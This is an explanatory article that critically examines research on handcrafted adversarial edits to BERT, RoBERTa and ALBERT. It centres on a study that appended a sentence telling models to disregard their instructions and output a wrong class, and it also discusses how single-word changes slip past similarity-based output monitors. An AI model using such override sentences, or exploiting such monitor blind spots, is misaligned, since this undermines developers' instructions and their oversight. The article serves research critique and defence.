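# Handcrafted adversarial examples against masked language models: how small word-level changes alter classifier outputs

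## How masked language models classify text, and what counts as a small change

Text classification assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sport" or "business" for a news story. Many text classifiers are masked language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which researchers at Google released in October 2018. RoBERTa is a later variant with a revised training procedure, and ALBERT is a smaller variant that needs less memory.

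People can change the output of these classifiers by editing a word or two by hand, sometimes without changing the correct label. Researchers have taken such cases as evidence that text classifiers are brittle. The strength of that evidence depends on how close the classifier already was to choosing another label, what the correct label is after the edit, and what the researchers counted as a small edit. A success rate alone doesn't include these details.

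### Training on hidden words

Before BERT processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller of the two original models), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information among all positions in the text. The output vector at each position therefore depends on the words before and after it, whereas a GPT-type model uses only the words before it.

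In the training procedure that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*, a program picks 15% of the token positions in a text at random. It replaces the token with a mask token, [MASK], at 80% of the chosen positions and with a random token at 10%, and leaves the original in place at the remaining 10%. If the fourth position in "my dog is hairy" is chosen, the network usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", occasionally "my dog is apple", and occasionally the original sentence. For each chosen position, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the original token.

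Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which here is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the original token. The loss is 3.0 if "hairy" gets a probability of 0.05 and 0.69 if it gets 0.5. A text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, provides about 77 such predictions, about 61 of them at mask tokens.

Training includes random and unchanged tokens because the mask token never appears when people later use the model as a classifier. The input doesn't mark which words the program has swapped, so training pushes the network towards a useful vector at every position. The exact mix of masked, random and unchanged tokens had little effect on later fine-tuning. Across six versions, accuracy on a benchmark of sentence pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.4%. BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The training text was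 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, which nobody had to label.

### From hidden words to a label

None of this training involves the categories "positive" and "negative". One way to get a label from the model anyway is to use fill-mask prediction as a classifier. A person adds a phrase such as "Overall, the film was" and a mask after the review, then compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" at the mask. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, use the field's term "verbalizer" for a word that stands for a label, and note that results can vary a good deal between verbalizers of similar meaning. This is a problem for anyone studying small edits, since part of the instability may come from the choice of verbalizer rather than the text.

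A masked language model used off the shelf, with no further training, can fill a blank with any word in its vocabulary, so a person has to judge whether a new word amounts to a new answer. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT this way.

The more common route is fine-tuning, or training the model further on texts that people have labelled. BERT's software puts a special classification token at the start of every text. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, which multiplies the final vector at that position by a table of weights to produce one score per label. For two labels and a vector of 768 numbers, the table holds 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million already in the network. Training then adjusts all these weights together. Devlin and colleagues made three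 passes over the labelled data for each of their language-understanding tasks. They say that anyone with the trained model could replicate each of their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI processors.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for $K$ labels, the probability of label $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}.$$

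Suppose a review gets a score of 1.2 for "negative" and 0.8 for "positive". The exponentials are 3.32 and 2.23, so the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the classifier outputs "negative". Changing one word then lowers the "negative" score by 0.3, to 0.9, and raises the "positive" score by 0.3, to 1.1. The probabilities become 45% and 55%, and the output changes to "positive", which is called a label flip.

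The same shift has little effect on a review that starts with scores of 4.0 and −1.0. The probability of "negative" falls from 99.3% to 98.8%, and the label does not change. A flip alone is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the classifier responded to the edit, because it also depends on the margin before the edit. Studies that report probabilities as well as labels are more informative. Probabilities also let researchers measure word saliency, the change in the model's confidence when someone removes or hides a word.

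Fine-tuned classifiers of this kind are still used alongside large generative models, mainly because they are cheap. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three of them with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer generative models have since overtaken. On news topics, RoBERTa scored 94.6 on macro F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all labels equally), against 91.4 for the best generative set-up. On long film reviews, Claude led by 96.5 to 94.8, but a million requests cost $843 to $2,120 with the generative models and $12 to $33 with the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' speed advantage is less clear than the paper's summary suggests, since GPT-4o's median response on those film reviews took 345 milliseconds and BERT's took 480.

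Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, found that BERT-like models did better on tasks that can be solved from surface patterns, while generative models did better on tasks that require world knowledge or deeper meaning. Clavié and colleagues reported in early 2025 that encoder-only models, the family that includes BERT, accounted for most downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. Small edits also matter for some related systems. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran word-swap attacks on models that rank search results and on reward models, which score generative models' answers during training.

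### Why text has no invisible change

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as an input that the model handles correctly, changed by a perturbation so that the model fails in a way the attacker specified beforehand. For a classifier, the attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label, which are the same goal when there are only two labels.

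Changing a classifier's label is not enough to make an edit an adversarial attack, since replacing a whole review with a different one can also change the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a list of constraints. An attack on a model $F$ turns an input $x$ into $x_{adv}$, and it succeeds only if a goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ and every constraint $C_i(x, x_{adv})$ are true. Most disputes about the evidence concern which constraints to impose and how strictly to apply them.

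Their opening example is a line from a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A BERT classifier fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes reviews labelled it negative. Changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive. (The caption gives the labels in the opposite order, but the printed predictions and the sentence's meaning both put "negative" first.) An automatic search found this edit, so it is not handcrafted, though a person could have made it by hand.

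A small change to an image is simple to define because each pixel is a number, commonly between 0 and 255. A person will not notice if every pixel moves by one or two units. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a 2019 survey, lists the three usual measures of such changes: $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. If $L_\infty$ is small enough, the two images look identical, so the correct label must be the same for both.

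Words cannot be changed in such fine steps. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "films", and the difference between two words' positions in the model's vocabulary means nothing because the numbering is arbitrary. Of the three image measures, only the count of changed items has an obvious counterpart in text. Morris and colleagues point out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Roth and colleagues record one exception, in which an attacker inserts zero-width characters or swaps a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet, changing the character codes but not what appears on the screen. Replacing one word with another always changes the text a reader sees.

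Changes to an image can be kept too small to see, but changes to text need some other limit. Morris and colleagues sort the possible limits into four kinds and illustrate them with "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The first requires an edit to preserve meaning, which rules out "a winter's day". The second requires the edited text to be as grammatical as the original, which rules out "Shall I compares thee". The third limits how far the characters can differ from the original. The fourth requires the text to look unmodified, a test that "Am I gonna compare thee" would fail in a Shakespeare sonnet. Software can count characters reliably, but researchers still set their automatic filters for meaning and grammar against human checks.

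### Edits that keep the right answer and edits that change it

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, shows an automatic attack called BAE changing the end of a film review from "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting" to "you'll be rewarded with some bad acting". A classifier should move from positive to negative on this edit, so counting the change as a successful attack mistakes a correct answer for an error.

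Changing "film" to "films" is a label-preserving edit. The correct label stays the same, so the model is wrong if its prediction flips. Changing "fine" to "bad" is a label-changing edit, and the model is wrong if it keeps the old label. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the text and the task. You can't tell from the model's behaviour, which may be the same in both cases.

Using only one kind of edit limits what a test can establish. A classifier that never changes a text's label, however the text is edited, would score perfectly on label-preserving edits and fail on every label-changing one. A classifier that changes its label after any edit would do the opposite. A low attack success rate, meaning that only a small share of attacked texts change label, could therefore come from a good classifier or from one that ignores most of its input.

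Researchers usually assume that a change that preserves a text's meaning also preserves its correct label, which is mostly safe for sentiment or topic. Morris and colleagues show that this can fail when the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, since replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. More often, a change alters the meaning but not the label. For example, moving a screening from Tuesday to Wednesday changes what a review says but not whether it is favourable.

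### Measuring the size of an edit

The simplest measure of a change's size is the number of words changed. Dividing this by the number of words in the text gives the substitution rate, which can be compared across texts of different lengths, such as a one-line comment and a page-long review. Both measures treat all replacements alike, so changing "film" to "films" counts as much as changing "film" to "elephant".

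Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is a finer measure. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, usually counted in characters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, a 2024 paper, gives the examples of "Hello" and "Helo", which are 1 apart, and "Hello" and "Haloo", which are 2 apart. The standard calculation compares the two strings from the front. If the first characters match, it drops both without adding to the distance. If they differ, it adds 1 and uses whichever of a replacement, a deletion or an insertion gives the lowest total.

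A distance of 5 is large for a single word and trivial for a page, so researchers often rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Branch and colleagues use the formula

$$\frac{2 \cdot GLD(X,Y)}{\alpha\,(|X| + |Y|) + GLD(X,Y)},$$

in which $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the lengths of the two texts, $GLD$ is the generalised Levenshtein distance (the same minimum, but with a cost that the user may set for each kind of edit), and $\alpha$ is the cost of an insertion or deletion. When every edit costs 1, $\alpha$ is 1, the version in Abydos, an open-source library of text distances. The formula comes from Yujian and Bo (2007), in *A Normalized Levenshtein Distance Metric*, who objected that earlier rescaled distances broke the triangle inequality, the rule that going from X to Z directly can never be longer than going by way of Y.

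Other versions of normalized edit distance exist, and their values are not interchangeable. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) divides the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Two five-letter words with no letters in common have a normalized distance of 1, the maximum, under this method. The same pair has a distance of 10/15, or 0.67, under Yujian and Bo's formula with all edit costs set to 1.

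Set-overlap distances ignore order and ask how many items, usually words, two texts share. If X and Y now stand for the sets of words, the Jaccard distance is

$$1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

and the Sørensen–Dice distance is

$$1 - \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}.$$

Both give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" a distance of zero.

Cosine distance compares vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

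$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 0 when they point the same way. The vectors may be plain word counts, in which case the measure is another form of overlap, or embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to words or texts so that similar uses lie close together. Embeddings can register that "film" and "movie" are near-synonyms, which counting letters cannot. They have a weakness in exactly the place where it hurts, though. As Roth and colleagues explain, ordinary word embeddings also put antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" close together, because they turn up in similar contexts.

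BERTScore compares individual tokens by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which come from a model such as BERT and so depend on the surrounding words. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Averaging over one text gives precision, averaging over the other gives recall, and F1 combines the two. Unlike a distance, the score is higher when the texts are more similar.

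The edit changes one of the ten words in the sentence about the soundtrack. Counting spaces but not the full stop, the sentence goes from 52 characters to 53, so the normalised edit distance is 2·1 / (52 + 53 + 1), or 0.019. Here are the same calculations beside those for the 16-word sentence about the acting.

| Measure | "film" to "films" | "fine" to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 of 10 | 1 of 16 |
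| Substitution rate | 10% | 6% |
| Edit distance in characters | 1 | 4 |
| Normalised edit distance (α = 1) | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Jaccard distance between word sets | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Sørensen–Dice distance between word sets | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Right answer after the edit | unchanged | reversed |

The edit that reverses the verdict is smaller than the other by substitution rate and by both overlap measures, but larger by edit distance. Its edit distance of 0.047 is still close to the bottom of the scale and would fall within any limit loose enough to be useful. Counting words instead of characters raises the normalised edit distance for "films" from 0.019 to 0.095. A limit on size can keep an edited text near the original, but someone still has to check the correct label separately.

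A limit on edit distance allows robustness to be defined exactly. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, a 2025 paper, requires the score of the right label to stay above the score of every other label for every text within edit distance $k$ of the original. The pair "film" and "films" is a counterexample at $k = 1$, which is enough to show that one classifier is not robust on one sentence. Estimating how many other sentences have a neighbour that flips the label requires running the test over many texts and reporting the failures along with the successes.

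## Forty handwritten prompts against BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

Branch and colleagues applied one kind of edit to 40 prompts and counted how often the output changed. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble, which develops safeguards for AI systems and paid for the study. The team had noticed that GPT-3, OpenAI's generative model, would abandon a classification task and output a wrong class if someone added a sentence telling it to. In the one example they print, GPT-3 gave the wrong class a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than that of the right class. They then tried the same edit on three masked language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. All the counts in the study come from these three models, since it reports no success rate for GPT-3.

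### The prompts and the added sentence

The researchers ran fill-mask prediction on the base versions of the three models from Hugging Face, without fine-tuning. They kept the software's default setting, which returns the five most probable words for each blank.

Each prompt asked for the class of some item. The researchers recorded the model's output before and after adding a sentence that told the model to disregard its instructions and put the item in a named wrong class. The paper includes a template for this sentence but none of the 40 prompts. Suppose a prompt asks what kind of thing a banana is, and the model fills the blank with "fruit". The added sentence might then name "metal" as the class.

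Branch and colleagues treated the model's first output as the "gold standard", whatever it was. People then compared the outputs from before and after the addition, marking a case TRUE if the classification had changed in meaning and FALSE otherwise. A simple program would have counted "Fruit" and "fruit" as different answers. The paper doesn't report how many people did the checking or how often they agreed.

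A TRUE mark also doesn't show what the new answer was. A change from "fruit" to "stone" gets the same mark as a change from "fruit" to "metal", although only "metal" would suggest that the model had picked up the class in the added sentence.

### How many outputs changed

The classification changed on 17 of the 40 prompts (42.5%) for BERT and on 27 (67.5%) for both RoBERTa and ALBERT. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 29% to 58% for BERT and 52% to 80% for the other two. These intervals also assume that the prompts are a random sample of some larger set, which handwritten prompts are not.

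The shares may instead be percentages of all the candidate words. The researchers collected 200 outputs per model before the addition and 200 after it, which matches five candidates for each of 40 prompts. If people marked every candidate, the counts would be 85 and 135 of 200. That would be weaker evidence, because a model's fourth and fifth choices are often nearly tied with other words, and almost any change to the text could reorder them. The paper gives no probabilities for the three masked language models, so readers can't tell how much more likely each model's first answers were than the alternatives.

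Branch and colleagues also measured how similar the outputs were before and after the addition, both for the answer word alone and for the whole sequence of text containing it. One of their measures was BLEU, a score originally developed for machine translation. It measures the share of word runs in one text that also occur in another, and a perfect match scores 1. BLEU-1 uses single words, and BLEU-4 combines runs of one to four words.

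| Model | Outputs changed | Edit distance, answer word (mean / median) | Edit distance, whole sequence (mean / median) | BLEU-4 (mean) | BERTScore F1 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17 of 40 | 0.37 / 0 | 0.014 / 0 | 0.997 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 27 of 40 | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.026 / 0.020 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| ALBERT | 27 of 40 | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.033 / 0.046 | 0.984 | 0.89 |

The edit distances use Yujian and Bo's scale from 0 to 1. The other whole-sequence distances were just as low, with means of at most 0.046 for Jaccard and 0.024 for both Sørensen–Dice and cosine.

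### The claim about quality measures

From these figures, Branch and colleagues argue that the usual measures of text quality miss small, single-word changes. The claim is most persuasive as a warning about automatic monitoring. A company might check its classifier by comparing each new output with a trusted earlier one and raising an alarm when the two are less than half alike. An attacker who changes only the word that gives the classification leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Every mean sequence distance in the study was below 0.05 and every mean BLEU score was above 0.98, so the alarm would not sound. BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of spellings, might have done better, but its medians were also well above 0.5.

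The advice about monitoring is sound, because whole-text similarity is unreliable for catching a change in one decisive word. The figures are much weaker evidence about BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, because most of the effect follows from how the measures work.

Turning "fruit" into "metal" takes five replacements. (Both words contain a "t", but in different positions, and lining them up would cost more edits than it saved.) The normalised edit distance between the two words is therefore

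$$\frac{2 \cdot 5}{5 + 5 + 5} = 0.67.$$

If the same swap happens inside a sentence of 150 characters, the distance is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 5}{150 + 150 + 5} = 0.03.$$

Replacing $d$ characters in a text of $L$ characters gives $2d/(2L + d)$, which reaches 0.5 only when $d$ is two-thirds of $L$. An alarm set at 0.5 would therefore need 100 changed characters in a 150-character sentence, more than any ordinary word contains. Correcting "metal" to "fruit" also gives 0.03, so the figure doesn't distinguish introducing an error from correcting one.

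BLEU behaves similarly. If only the last word of a 25-word sentence changes, BLEU-1 is 24/25, or 0.96, and BLEU-4 is about the same. If 27 of 40 outputs change this way and the other 13 score 1, the mean is about 0.97. The reported means are even higher, which suggests that the sequences were longer than 25 words or that the software counted units smaller than words.

Distances between the answer words alone are larger, but they reflect spelling. "Metal" and "medal" are 0.18 apart, while the near-synonyms "film" and "movie" are 0.71 apart, further than "fruit" and "metal". The overlap measures seem to have the same problem. RoBERTa's median Jaccard distance for answer words was 0.67, but if the software had treated each word as one item, every distance would have been 0 or 1. It was probably comparing letters or groups of letters.

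### A criterion that counts unchanged answers as successful attacks

Branch and colleagues define a failed attack as one that leaves BLEU and BERTScore below 0.5 and the distances above 0.5. This is backwards as a test of the models, because an attack would count as successful if the model ignored the added sentence and gave the same answer as before, with a distance of 0 and a BLEU score of 1. A model would also count as robust if it replaced every answer with something unrecognisable.

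People found that BERT's output changed on 17 of the 40 prompts. The other 23 outputs stayed the same, so the median distance is 0. The zero is consistent with the attack usually doing nothing, which is a simpler explanation than Branch and colleagues' view that the measures missed the attack. They also suggest that ALBERT is the more robust model because its distances are the highest, although its answer changed on 27 prompts, compared with 17 for BERT.

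The criterion does make sense for the narrower question of whether a similarity check would detect a change that had occurred. Answering that requires excluding the unchanged outputs. The paper doesn't separate them, but assuming they all had a distance of 0 allows a rough correction. Dividing BERT's mean answer-word distance of 0.37 by 0.425, the share of its outputs that changed, gives about 0.86 for the changed outputs. The same calculation gives about 0.67 for RoBERTa and 0.92 for ALBERT. All three are above 0.5, so a check on the answer word alone would, on average, have detected the changes. The corrected whole-sequence distances are only 0.03 to 0.05, close to the figure for "fruit" and "metal" in a 150-character sentence.

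BERTScore doesn't fit this pattern, and the reason is unclear. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, note that two identical texts get a score of 1. If most of BERT's outputs were identical before and after, its median BERTScore should be 1, but the reported median is 0.74. Probably the edit distances and BERTScores were computed on different pairs of texts, or one of the two measures was computed in an unusual way.

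### Can BERTScore and sentence encoders be fooled?

Branch and colleagues were surprised that BERTScore stayed high. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) had found the measure robust to adversarial examples, so Branch and colleagues suggest that its failure here may point to a larger weakness in the models' design. The measure was designed to handle paraphrases that word-matching gets wrong. For example, given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first sentence shares more words with the reference.

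BERTScore's robustness test used pairs of questions that contain almost the same words in a different order, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". It measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore fell from 0.76 on ordinary question pairs to 0.69 on the scrambled ones, while BLEU fell from 0.71 to 0.53. BERTScore did better than BLEU, but it still got nearly one comparison in three wrong, which is too many for a dependable detector. The test also concerned word order, whereas Branch and colleagues studied the replacement of one word with another.

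The 0.5 threshold is a separate problem. BERTScore can in principle run from −1 to 1, but nearly all real scores fall in a narrow band near the top. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the measure's authors, reports that scores are often between 0.85 and 0.95 when the embeddings come from the large version of RoBERTa. The authors recommend subtracting a baseline $b$, the average score of sentences paired at random, and stretching what remains:

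$$\hat{X} = \frac{X - b}{1 - b}.$$

In their example, rescaling lowers an average of 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a baseline of about 0.84. Two unrelated sentences would score about 0.84 before rescaling, so a threshold of 0.5 would almost never detect a mismatch. Branch and colleagues don't name the model behind their BERTScores, so this baseline may not apply to those scores. If it does, RoBERTa's median of 0.88 would become 0.28, which is closer to the score for a random pair than to the score for a match.

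Morris (2020) attacked the similarity measures directly in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, which gives better evidence on whether BERTScore can be fooled. Many automatic attacks use such a measure to check that an edited text keeps its meaning. If the measure is wrong, the researcher blames the classifier for the measure's error. In one of Morris's examples, "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down". A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another correctly changed its answer, but the similarity measure still rated the two versions as close.

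Morris's program replaced at least three words in a text with their antonyms and searched for versions that still had a high similarity score. It ran this search against BERTScore and against the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Morris then scored each measure on how many genuine adversarial examples it accepted before it began to accept these reversed texts. The Universal Sentence Encoder did better in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, and the paper's summary calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" for this purpose. That wording overstates the results, since the gap between the two measures ranged from 0.001 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search also found reversed texts less than half as often as it found genuine adversarial examples. Both measures can still give reversed texts high scores, though, and Morris observes that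 a single swap affects either score less as the sentence gets longer. Embeddings therefore don't remove the problem that makes sequence-level edit distances so small.

Choosing words by hand can test this more cleanly than a search can. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) compares the similarity scores that 60 sentence encoders gave to pairs of original and altered sentences. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and wrote variants of each, spending 72 hours on the synonyms and antonyms alone. In "And that is why it is (or was) illegal", they replaced "illegal" with "illegitimate" in one variant and "legal" in another. Other variants contained a typing error, an unrelated word or an added "not".

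Most encoders trained without labelled sentence pairs barely responded to negation. Some rated a sentence as closer to its own negation than to a version with a synonym. Encoders trained mainly on paraphrases and on pairs labelled as contradiction did much better, giving low similarity scores to both negations and antonyms. Another group, trained on 1.17 billion sentence pairs of many kinds, was also insensitive to negation. Only 0.24% of those pairs were marked for contradiction. Two encoders with almost the same score on standard benchmarks (81.07 and 81.12) responded quite differently to these edits.

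Embeddings can reflect a reversal of meaning if the encoder's training data requires it. An off-the-shelf encoder may not have had such training, and its benchmark score won't show whether it did. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) reports that five encoders similarly missed the effect of changing the order of three words in a sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that filtering by sentence similarity doesn't reliably exclude replacements that change the meaning.

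BERTScore can still detect some changed words. Hanna and Bojar found that it scored two correct translations as more alike than a correct one and a faulty one in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It did so every time when the fault came from an ambiguous word, which usually leads to an obviously wrong choice of vocabulary, but only 43% of the time for small grammatical words such as prepositions. "Metal" in place of "fruit" is an obvious vocabulary error, so a BERTScore check that compared candidates with each other, instead of using a fixed threshold, might well have caught it. The similarity measures and the threshold are therefore a more likely explanation for the high scores than an unexplained weakness in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

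### What the added sentence changed

The distances Branch and colleagues report are between outputs, although they edited the input and describe their method as minimising the distance between texts. The paper is inconsistent, and in places describes these as distances between the altered prompt and the original. BERT's median of 0 rules that out, because it would mean that prompts with an added sentence were identical to the originals.

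The input distance, measured as normalised edit distance, is $k/(L + k)$ when $k$ characters are inserted into a text of $L$ characters. This is the inserted share of the new text. The template is about 60 characters long with short words filled in, so adding it to a 150-character prompt gives a distance of 0.29, and to a 40-character prompt, 0.60. These distances are about ten to twenty times the 0.03 for swapping one word in a 150-character sentence. The 17 and 27 changed outputs are therefore not evidence that these models react to *small* edits, though a large edit can still expose a real weakness.

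The added sentence also functions differently in each kind of model. GPT-3 users write instructions and expect the model to carry them out, but BERT was trained to predict hidden words, and nothing in that training rewarded it for following instructions. BERT processes the added sentence as more context for the blank, and that context includes the class name "metal". Misleading words placed before a blank can change a masked language model's prediction without a command, so "metal" could have affected the answer just by being there.

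Branch and colleagues did not test the additional versions of each prompt that could separate these explanations. One version could mention the wrong class without any command, as in "Some shops also sell metal". Another could keep the command but name the right class, and a third could add an unrelated sentence of the same length. If the sentence about shops changed as many outputs as the command did, the command would have added nothing. If the unrelated sentence did too, the wrong class would also be irrelevant, and the result would show only that these models give unstable answers when a prompt gets longer.

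The study also didn't define correct answers independently of the models' outputs. If a model first labelled a banana a "fruit", a change to "metal" is an error. But a masked language model with no fine-tuning may just as easily start with a word that isn't a class at all, and the study would then count a later change to "fruit" as a successful attack. This could have happened often, since Hanna and Bojar cite research showing that BERT has a limited ability to predict which categories things belong to. A changed output is therefore a sign of instability, but only sometimes an error.

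Even with a list of right answers, someone would still have to decide the right answer after each edit. A banana is still a fruit, so the edit seems to preserve the label. Yet a person who received the whole prompt from one sender might reasonably answer "metal", because the last sentence asked for it. Calling that answer wrong assumes that the last sentence came from someone with no authority to give instructions. That assumption is natural when a developer writes the instructions and a stranger supplies the text, but BERT has no way to represent the difference. Confusingly, the paper also describes the method as replacing the item to be classified with a word of very different meaning. If that happened in any of the prompts, a new classification would be correct.

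The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It reports 2,800 outputs from seven models at 400 each, but it lists only four models, which would have produced 1,600 outputs. Its score tables cover three. Branch and colleagues posted the paper in September 2022 and have not issued a revised version.

### Later uses of the study

Later writers have mostly cited the paper for its GPT-3 results. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms and failures, includes it as *Report 2076* under an incident in which people hijacked a Twitter bot built on GPT-3. McHugh and Cefalu, who co-wrote the original study, present it as foundational research in *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025). That paper states that the tests on GPT-3, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT demonstrated a widespread vulnerability to inserted instructions. For the three masked language models, that claim goes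 well beyond the evidence, since the tests never separated the effect of an instruction from the effect of a misleading word. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists the study in a table with BERT as its model and doesn't mention GPT-3 in that entry. None of these works reran the 40 prompts or added the missing controls.

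## Negation, misleading words and Winograd sentences

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, put one misleading word in front of a factual statement and recorded how BERT filled the blank. In a separate test, they inserted "not" into the statement. The first test resembles one that Branch and colleagues never ran in their later work, of whether naming a wrong class near the blank, without any command, is enough to change a masked language model's answer. The statements concern facts with known answers, so errors are easier to identify than with the 40 prompts.

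### Two edits with opposite errors

The statements come from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that other researchers built to measure how many facts a language model can recall. For most of them, software fills in the subject of a template such as "X was born in Y" and masks the object. Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" or a similar word by hand into each template or question, which gave 42,867 negated statements. Of these, 39,566 come from only 44 templates, so there were far fewer handwritten edits than statements.

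BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, answered "Plato" to both "Platonism is named after [MASK]" and "Platonism is not named after [MASK]". Inserting "not" is a label-changing edit, so the second answer is wrong. Adding "Microsoft?" before "Lexus is owned by [MASK]" made BERT-large switch from "Toyota" to "Microsoft". The added word, which the paper calls a misprime, has no bearing on who owns Lexus, so "Toyota" is still correct.

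The table gives the results for BERT-large. The last two columns cover only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

| Type of fact | First answer unchanged after "not" | Right answers lost, random misprime | Right answers lost, high-ranked wrong answer as misprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 20.1% | 11.7% | 99.5% |
| Date of birth | 0.3% | 72.0% | 100% |
| Place of death | 13.2% | 14.8% | 98.9% |
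| One-to-one relations, such as capitals | 22.7% | 12.7% | 30.1% |
| Many-to-one relations | 45.0% | 22.1% | 59.9% |
| Many-to-many relations | 54.2% | 26.6% | 58.7% |
| Common-sense statements | 31.3% | 52.1% | 82.9% |
| Reworded quiz questions | 41.9% | 33.3% | 68.6% |

When the rows are weighted by size, BERT-large kept its first answer after "not" about 42% of the time. That is a poor result, but it doesn't support the paper's broader statement that these models do not distinguish negated from ordinary statements. Not all of the repeated answers are errors, because the count includes questions that BERT-large first got wrong. If the model wrongly gives Paris as someone's birthplace, repeating the answer in "was not born in Paris" produces a true statement. The misprime test, which required a correct first answer, used only 11,165 questions, about a quarter as many. The repetition rate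 among those questions could be higher or lower than 42%.

Kassner and Schütze also compared the model's full ranking of candidate words with and without "not". The rankings were very similar, but a reviewer objected that any two sentences built on the same template might produce similar rankings. To test this, they compared pairs such as "Einstein born in [MASK]" and "Newton born in [MASK]". For most types of fact, changing the person altered the ranking more than adding "not" did. This is better evidence of weak sensitivity to negation than the overlap in first answers.

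Software chose most of the misprimes, so only part of that test is handcrafted. For two of the sources, people removed words that happened to be correct answers. The mildest version used a random word, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in [MASK]". The harshest used a wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked near the top. The paper reports that precision fell by more than 60 points in most cases under the harshest version. That holds for five of the eight rows, but those rows contain only 696 of the 11,165 questions. Over all the questions, precision fell by about 60%, compared with 23% for random words.

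Misprimes sometimes changed the model's probabilities greatly, although a high-ranked wrong answer may need only a small increase to become the top prediction. If the printed log probabilities are natural logarithms, BERT-large gave Moscow 30% and Kiev 20% as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine. Adding "Kiev?" in front raised Kiev to nearly 100% and lowered Moscow to 0.2%. Moving the misprime farther from the question helped only a little. With 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between them, the loss on many-to-one relations was still 41%.

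Kassner and Schütze attribute both failures to associations between words. "Quran" and "religious" often occur together in the training text, so BERT predicts "religious" near "Quran" with or without a "not" between them. A misprime supplies a competing association. Random words did less harm, which plain copying would not explain, so the model seems mainly to repeat words that suit the blank, such as another city for a birthplace. The same explanation could account for the changed answers in Branch and colleagues' study.

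The paper assumes that people would ignore the misprimes, but reports no test of this. "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of Kiev" is plausible text, in which the second sentence answers the question. Repeating the word can therefore be a reasonable prediction for a model trained to predict text, even though this makes the model an unreliable source of facts.

### Sentences from experiments on people

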